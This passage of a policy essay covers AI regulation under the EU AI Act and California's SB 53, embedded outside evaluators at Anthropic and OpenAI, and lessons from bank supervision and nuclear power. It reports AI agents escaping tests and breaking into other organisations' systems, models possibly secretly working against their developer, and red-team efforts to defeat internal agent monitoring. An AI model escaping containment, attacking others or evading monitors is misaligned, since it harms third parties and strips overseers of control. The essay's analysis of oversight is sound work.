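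The European Commission can start by demanding documents and information under *Article 91*. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. It can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to respond before the Commission fines it, and can challenge the fine in the EU's highest court.

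California's attorney general would have to prove about fifteen violations to reach even the lower of those two sums. But the European Commission has few staff to use its enforcement powers. The Next Web counted 36 people in the Commission's enforcement unit when the powers took effect.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, partly makes up for this. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, as *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, and it can ask the Commission to request information. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk,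 who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, among the members. Wijk has read far more of the agents' transcripts than most officials will. But OpenAI had the right to keep non-public information out of that investigation's report, so he may not be free to tell the panel everything he knows.

At a special meeting on 9 October, the AI Act scientific panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the initial areas of the panel's regular work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and related social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Research automation is not on the list and would have to be covered under loss of control or evaluations. The Commission's staff are still following it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI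 Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they briefed another advisory body in November on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

| Question | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How does the law treat automated research? | Not named | A capability that can raise systemic risk, named in the code of practice |
| Who must produce the evidence? | The developer | The developer, with outside evaluators for many models |
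| Who receives it? | The public gets redacted summaries; the Office of Emergency Services gets confidential ones | The Commission, with some summaries for the public |
| Who may dispute it? | The attorney general, in court | The Commission, with help from the scientific panel |
| What if the developer is wrong? | Up to $1 million per violation, but an honest and reasonable mistake is probably lawful | Orders to reduce the risk, removal from the market, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |

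Both laws make developers the first source of evidence on every danger, including pathogens and cyberattacks. This somewhat weakens the claim that the definition of the danger determines how much authority developers have. The definition still affects whether anyone can check their evidence. If a developer reported that its model was useless for hacking, the British AI Security Institute could test the model on Zero Energy. Officials would have no comparable test for a report that a model had not sped up research.

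### Whether research is exempt

The Commission's first investigations may show how far its powers reach inside a company. It first used those powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported, it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office thought them insufficient.

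The companies had to list every case in which a model got out of containment, and say whether each case affected the EU and what they had since changed. Uuk writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. None of the questions described in the public accounts concerns the speed of the companies' research.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, according to AGORA's copy of the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this work. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comment that it is a stretch to say a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test.

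An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the law "in the testing phase", but thought the law would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The Act's wording gives both sides an argument. Under Article 2, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real computers at Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the *development* of their models, as well as from their sale or use. If the exemption removed all development from the law, the word "development" in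 Article 55 would have very little effect. A company could reply that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, when the developer must account for how it was made.

By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it might do so that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, which goes further than what the official said in October. If the law applies only once a model escapes, companies can keep their research outside it as long as nothing gets out. Under the sources' theory, a company could break the law by assessing risk poorly, even if no model escaped.

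### A company that doubles its speed

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million finds that one of its unreleased models has doubled the speed of its AI research. The developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, plans to sell it in Europe eventually, and has signed the European code of practice. No model has escaped the developer's control, nobody has been hurt, and no customer has used the new model.

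| Duty | Does it apply yet? | Who would learn of the doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| California: follow the published framework | Yes, as far as the framework covers internal use | Staff at the company |
| California: summarise assessments of internal use | Yes, if the company has assessed catastrophic risk from that use | The Office of Emergency Services, if the summary mentions it |
| California: report a critical safety incident | No | Nobody |
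| California: publish a report on the model | Only on release | Nobody yet |
| EU: notify the Commission that the model passes 10²⁵ operations | Yes, because of its size rather than what it has done | Nobody, since the notice concerns computing power |
| EU: assess systemic risks under the code | Probably, since the company plans to sell the model | Staff, and any outside evaluators who see the records |
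| EU: send a report on the model's risks | Only on release | Nobody yet |
| EU: report a serious incident | No | Nobody |

An official is therefore most likely to find out from the Californian summary, which the company writes. The company could describe the effect on research in general terms and conclude that the risk of 50 deaths in a single incident was low. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, so if the summary used the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" from Anthropic's August report, the office could not uncover a figure like 1.97, as METR did. The attorney general could sue over a misleading statement, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

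A company could also promise in its framework to take certain steps when research doubles in speed. California could then penalise the company for breaking that promise, so a commitment about research automation would have legal force because the developer chose to include it. Anthropic, however, published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes the policy containing its doubling threshold as voluntary, so it isn't clear that misjudging the doubling would break California law.

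In Europe, the research exemption is probably strongest in this case, because no model has escaped. An introductory passage of the Act also suggests that a model isn't on the market if its maker uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. Lawyers could argue about whether designing the next product is such a process. The Commission could still send questions, and the scientific panel could issue an alert if it had grounds for suspicion. It might find them in METR's public measurements, which show that models are improving faster but give little evidence of the cause.

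In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold. A developer that stayed private would not have to publish a prospectus, even if its research had sped up just as much.

### The argument for naming it in law

The best reason to add research automation is that, if it dramatically speeds up AI research, the time between the first sign of danger and the first injury could be much shorter than the laws allow for. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that officials need prompt warning of "ongoing and emerging risks", yet most of the incident duties begin only after an injury or worse. An annual review of definitions would also be slow if each year brought two years' progress.

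A legal duty could also produce evidence that outsiders can't otherwise get. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups call for officials who can verify claims about computing power and test results. The commercial objection is weaker than it was for METR's public report, because California already keeps its internal-use summaries confidential and could do the same with the underlying records.

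Opponents can reply that faster research injures nobody. It might produce better medicines or safety methods, and a law that classified it as catastrophic would penalize success. Lawmakers can avoid this by making acceleration a reason to report rather than a kind of harm. Europe's code already lists it as a source of risk, and present evidence justifies going about that far.

Measurement is a harder problem. When estimates vary as widely as METR's for Anthropic, a company's lawyers would have ample room to dispute whether it had crossed a legal limit of 2, and a company that feared crossing the limit would have a reason to measure less carefully. If lawmakers copied a developer's own threshold and index to save time, they would give that developer a large role in deciding what the law means.

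A duty that did not depend on a single number would avoid some of these problems. For example, a law could require every large developer to keep the same records of staff time, computing power and use of unreleased models, and to give them to a regulator on request, whether or not the developer thinks its research has doubled in speed. Several of the measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in March would fit such a law. The regulator could compare companies and look for changes that none of them had reported. Its staff would still have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of rapid hiring or one unusually good training run, which METR's researchers found difficult after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

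## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Until a law requires developers to hand over such records, outsiders can see them only if a company allows it. Anthropic and OpenAI both began allowing it in the autumn of 2026 through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and called on governments to require them at other developers. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. By November, Amodei had made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation.

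Outsiders used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which originated much earlier in development. A model might also sabotage its successor while only the company's staff are using it, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But METR's work at Anthropic supports that conclusion, because no test of a released model could have shown how much of the company's acceleration came from hiring.

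### The agreements

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work with this kind of access. They have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

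Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and then share evidence and conclusions with the public. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

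OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
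| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had made these agreements voluntarily and thought it had picked good organisations. But he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, saying in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The announcement gives the pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

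| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | METR, though Anthropic can decline requests for data | Transluce and OpenAI, in advance |
| What can the evaluators see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Transluce, with free computing power from OpenAI |
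| What can the company keep out of the report? | Non-public information | Non-public information, and every result about an unreleased model |
| Who can end or limit the access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also decides on requests for more |

Transluce will have at least one unreleased model to examine, but it is allowed to publish results only about released ones. If it found that the unreleased model was as prone to attacking other companies as the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

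OpenAI can also affect when findings appear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers often give software companies the same chance, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company has misjudged a risk, because the public may need to know before the company releases its next model.

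As OpenAI and the assessors describe them, the four assessments cover whether models misbehave and whether anyone would catch it, but not how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research institute GovAI, also puts monitoring, security controls and model alignment first. These are reasonable priorities a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But a group that is allowed to examine only misbehaviour won't produce a figure like METR's estimate for Anthropic, even with excellent access.

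### Who may talk to an evaluator

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, who can explain the company's records. In METR's interviews at Anthropic, researchers disagreed over whether hiring or AI mattered more. An official answer from the company would probably have given only one view.

OpenAI's agreements restrict these conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI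 replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. There is a fair reason for this rule, since an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip. But it would let OpenAI withhold confirmation of the kind of disagreement that METR found at Anthropic. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions, without saying what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

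Five weeks before these agreements, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about contact with evaluators. It announced the firings on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

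The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be sincere. OpenAI may believe that the researchers broke a legitimate rule about confidential information, and the researchers may believe that nobody can brief an evaluator usefully without sharing some. An outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and the instructions the researchers' managers gave them to decide between the two accounts. An OpenAI employee who wants to tell an evaluator something awkward has to consider what happened to three people who dealt with one. California's whistleblower protections would not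 cover a report to METR.

An embedded evaluator at OpenAI has a list of people they are approved to question and can request additions through a set procedure, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to question a bank's staff.

### Pay, hiring and friendship

Two critics attacked the whole idea within days of Amodei's September essay. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, granted that Amodei is sincere but argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that monitors without the state behind them come to serve the industry they are supposed to check.

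Karpf argued that the evaluators' pay would undermine their independence. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much and the money comes from people invested in Anthropic, he argued, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth of that while doing similar work beside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million the previous year, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

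METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, along with support from the British AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Paying all of METR's roughly 35 staff $400,000 a year would cost $14 million, so the commitments would cover five years of salaries if it spent them on nothing else. METR can therefore compete with the entry-level salaries that Karpf mentions. It can't match the eight- or nine-figure packages that companies offer top engineers, so he is probably right about the people METR would find hardest to replace.

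In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a more personal case against METR. It starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't make an evaluator more willing to publish findings that would hurt a friend.

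Gyges also traced METR's money. The charity Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation that METR later split off from. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh of the total, and METR could lose that much without closing.

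METR also accepts free use of the companies' models. Gyges points out that these models are the companies' main product and that access to them is worth a lot of money. If METR paid for access with donations, it would spend much of its budget at the company it was examining. That would also be odd, but at least the company could not use free access as leverage.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests which parts of such an arrangement matter. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories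 they audited cut their pollution. METR has solved the problem of payment better than the Gujarat auditors had. But Anthropic chose METR, as the factories had chosen their auditors, and no second team outside the two organizations can check METR's work against the full records.

Gyges's last two complaints are about METR's size and authority. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and METR's 35 could not even record everything the company does. METR also knows that Anthropic can ask it to leave. A law like the one Amodei proposes could prevent Anthropic and its competitors from expelling evaluators. Karpf suspects Amodei of wanting rules that copy what Anthropic already does, which would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. Even if he is right, that would not make the rule a bad one. The details would matter more, especially whether the company or a public body picked the evaluators.

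METR's record since then counts against the idea that it was never independent. Both critics wrote before METR published its November reports, which corrected Anthropic's public account of its threshold. That month, METR also prominently used its right to disclose redactions. It has published several other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found new weaknesses.

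This is a good record over about a year. Capture usually takes longer, and the test for it would be a case where METR had to choose between reporting an important finding and keeping its access to a company. The investigators admitted that worry about future invitations affected their report on OpenAI, which confirms that the pressure Gyges describes exists.

### Resident bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for his proposal, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round, and the history of these teams includes much of what Karpf and Gyges fear.

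After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report, based on staff interviews, described examiners who deferred to the banks, were slow to press concerns, and were afraid to contradict their managers. They relied on the banks for information and did not want to damage the relationship that gave them access to it. One employee told Beim of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, even if some might be disruptive.

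Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in 2011, was assigned to Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. They fired her after about seven months. The New York Fed said it did so because of her performance, and a court later dismissed her lawsuit. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists broadcast parts of the recordings in 2014. In one respect, her case undermines Amodei's comparison more than anything in Karpf's essay does, because the New York Fed had full legal authority and the deference Beim described did not come from the risk of being asked to leave.

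Having many examiners on site doesn't guarantee much either. JPMorgan Chase had roughly 110 resident examiners from two agencies in 2012, when it lost about $6 billion on trades made by its London office. None of the examiners worked in the unit responsible, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted data about the unit from some of its reports to them. METR has six people at Anthropic, so it depends much more on Anthropic to tell it where to look.

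Other evidence on bank supervision is more favourable. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, compared banks that received more of supervisors' time with similar banks that received less. The largest banks in each supervisory district tend to get extra attention, so the economists could match them with banks of similar size that ranked lower in other districts. The closely supervised banks held safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. The economists worked for the institution they were studying, but their method is public. Supervision seems to reduce ordinary risk, even though examiners failed badly before the crisis.

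Research on examiners' careers also complicates Karpf's point about hiring. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used CVs to track bank regulators' moves in and out of the industry. They found that more examiners left for banks when enforcement was strict, whereas more should have left when it was lax if examiners went easy on banks to win jobs there. Banks may have valued people who understood the rules more when enforcement was strict. An evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic might likewise do better by being known as a sharp critic. American law still requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods.

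Bank examiners and METR differ in what they can do with their findings. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, and their agencies can order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. However, their findings are confidential, and a bank isn't allowed to publish even its own rating. METR can publish its conclusions but can't order anything. Publishing gives METR some protection against the failures Beim found, because the public can read its reports and complain if they seem timid. Hardly anyone outside the New York Fed could have known how its examiners were behaving.

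Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum and with the capital of other banks. For AI, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether systems might escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could verify. Calling the work "auditing" therefore makes it sound more settled than it is. Cotra, giving her own view rather than METR's, concludes that the evidence should be public so that standards can develop without relying on private judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

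### Evidence without the power to act

Embedded access gives outside evaluators a good deal of evidence they could not get otherwise. The companies still decide which evidence that is. OpenAI does so through the scope of its agreement, and Anthropic through its right to decline requests. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should at least let readers see where the limits were.

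METR and Apollo learned to interpret evidence through years of testing models, before they had access inside AI companies. That access improves their ability because they can work with companies that would never show their records to one another. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' written reasoning. No company's own safety staff have seen inside all four. If METR repeated its acceleration study at OpenAI, it could say whether Anthropic's doubling was unusual, which neither company could do alone.

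Companies decide whether to act on what evaluators tell them, and sometimes they do. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee published the results of a three-week effort to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. When they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) also said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise its public February risk report along the lines discussed during METR's review. In both cases the company agreed with the change, which was fairly easy to make. An evaluator who told a company to postpone its best model for six months would be asking for much more and could not force the company to comply.

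Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate concerns. At OpenAI, concerns go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and since 2024 it has had the authority to delay a model's release. It could therefore act on evidence the public never sees, including results about unreleased models. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and outsiders could not tell whether it had read a warning and decided to ignore it.

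A law could require the unredacted report to go to a public authority as well. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model, and METR advises its AI Office on assessing loss of control. If the Commission could read what METR saw at Anthropic, it would have the evidence, people able to interpret it and the power to act on it. Under the present agreements, METR can give the Commission its published conclusions and general advice on methods, but it needs Anthropic's permission to share the confidential evidence behind those conclusions.

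## American nuclear power and the growth of independent expertise

An agency can have the evidence about a risk, people who understand it and the power to act on it, and still handle the risk badly. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had all three for nuclear reactors from 1954 until the mid-1970s, but the law also required it to get reactors built. Its critics began with no access to its records. Within a decade they had helped to tighten its safety rules and discredit the government's best-known estimate of the risk. They did this by building parallel expertise, meaning people and institutions able to judge a risk without permission, data or money from whoever is creating it. However, the critics always needed some of the AEC's data.

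### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when nuclear technology was a military secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the industry and gave the AEC three duties: building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that a single agency could not do all three, and that the AEC gave safety the lowest priority. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

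The AEC took advice from a panel of part-time reactor specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but did not have to follow it. When a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, the AEC granted the permit despite the panel's reservations. Congress supervised the AEC through a single Joint Committee, most of whose members wanted reactors built sooner. According to Power Magazine, the Joint Committee's staff often went on to work for the AEC.

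In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their best-known book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) use nuclear power to show how a policy monopoly forms and collapses. It forms during a wave of enthusiasm, when officials who share an industry's aims set up institutions that favour it. It ends when public understanding changes, other institutions gain a say and opponents find new places to challenge it. They write that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later thought it dangerous and "somehow devious". Walker and Wellock are less sure about the early enthusiasm. The AEC's chairman coined "too cheap to meter" in 1954, but they say neither his agency nor the industry shared his view.

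Disputes over nuclear power spread to new venues. In 1969 Minnesota limited one plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the new law on environmental review. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, adds that the new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to justify its claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider, and that other congressional committees challenged the Joint Committee's control.

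Some of the most effective critics worked for the AEC's own laboratories. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that if every American received the permitted dose of radiation, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought they were badly wrong, since nobody outside a plant's boundary would receive anything like that dose. But in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* reported that the two men faced a cut in their federal funding. Their case supports protecting dissenters, but it also shows that dissenters can change a rule without being right.

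### The water that missed the core

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling water. If a large pipe breaks, an emergency system has to refill the reactor before the fuel melts. Engineers had worried less about this with small reactors because they trusted the containment building to hold whatever melted. By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors about five times as powerful as those they had run. An Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded in 1967 that if emergency cooling failed in a reactor that size, the fuel might melt through the containment building.

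In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test site in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the simulated accident. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail, but they showed that the commission's methods for predicting such an accident could be wrong.

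The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it wrote interim safety rules. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new kind of reactor. When the news came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 and based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called the interim rules "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the national laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC opened a public hearing in January 1972, hoping to settle the matter once instead of in every licensing case.

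The AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor makers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups took part in the hearings. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied the coalition's technical knowledge. In *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, written for the Union, Ford and Kendall (1974) wrote that no earlier public hearing had let outsiders investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. AEC employees sat as the hearing board, which was not ideal, but the critics could and did cross-examine witnesses. The hearings took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

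The hearings exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts and put them on front pages. Researchers from Oak Ridge, another national laboratory, reported that the metal tubes holding the fuel became brittle under simulated accident conditions. Their evidence contributed to new limits on reactors' power. The safety panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, avoided such questioning. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it insisted that the public should see its advice only in written consensus reports. Such reports left out the members' disagreements.

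Walker and Wellock describe the resulting changes to the interim rules as small but important. The Union of Concerned Scientists had no reactor of its own to test, so it needed evidence from doubters at the laboratories, who needed somewhere to present it.

By then critics were saying that asking the AEC to regulate reactors was like "letting the fox guard the henhouse". A 1974 law abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The critics got the separation they wanted with help from Nixon, who had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, though apparently to license nuclear plants faster.

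### How likely is a meltdown?

The AEC had tried for years to distance itself from a study it had commissioned. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. A 1965 update, based on larger reactors, raised the possible deaths to perhaps 45,000. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a different account, in which the AEC released an accident study only after someone leaked it to the group in 1973.

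Brookhaven had estimated how bad an accident could be but not how likely one was. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate both. Wellock shows that the agency's leaders hoped for good publicity. Its general manager thought the new study would bury the old one, and a commissioner joked that he would oppose the new study if it showed a single death.

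Rasmussen's team used fault trees, in which an analyst starts from the disaster, works back to the failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if a fire destroys both pumps once in every 10,000 times they are needed, the true risk is about 100 times higher. Engineers call the loss of several parts to a single event a common-cause failure. In 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

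Companies' own calculations could go badly wrong for this reason. General Electric estimated that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when an ordinary fault required it to. Experts in three countries thought the chance was between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

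Wellock's history shows how far the official estimates of a serious accident varied, though they did not all define it the same way.

| Estimate | Chance for one reactor in one year |
|---|---|
| Poll of experts for the 1957 study | About 1 in a million |
| A contractor's estimate for the 1965 update | Up to 1 in 500 |
| A second estimate for the same update | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion |
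| Rasmussen's rough figure in 1973, before most of the fault-tree work | 1 in a million |
| Rasmussen's draft in 1974 | 1 in 17,000 |

The draft's figure, which would mean an accident about every 17 years with 1,000 reactors, surprised even Rasmussen. Much of the risk came from small leaks and human error, whereas regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes.

The NRC gave the public a more comforting version of the findings. Its October 1975 press release for the final report said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents. The executive summary compared Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as air crashes. Henry Kendall, a physics professor at MIT, had already led a critique of the draft for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The critics argued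 that the study seriously underestimated the danger (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*).

### The Lewis review

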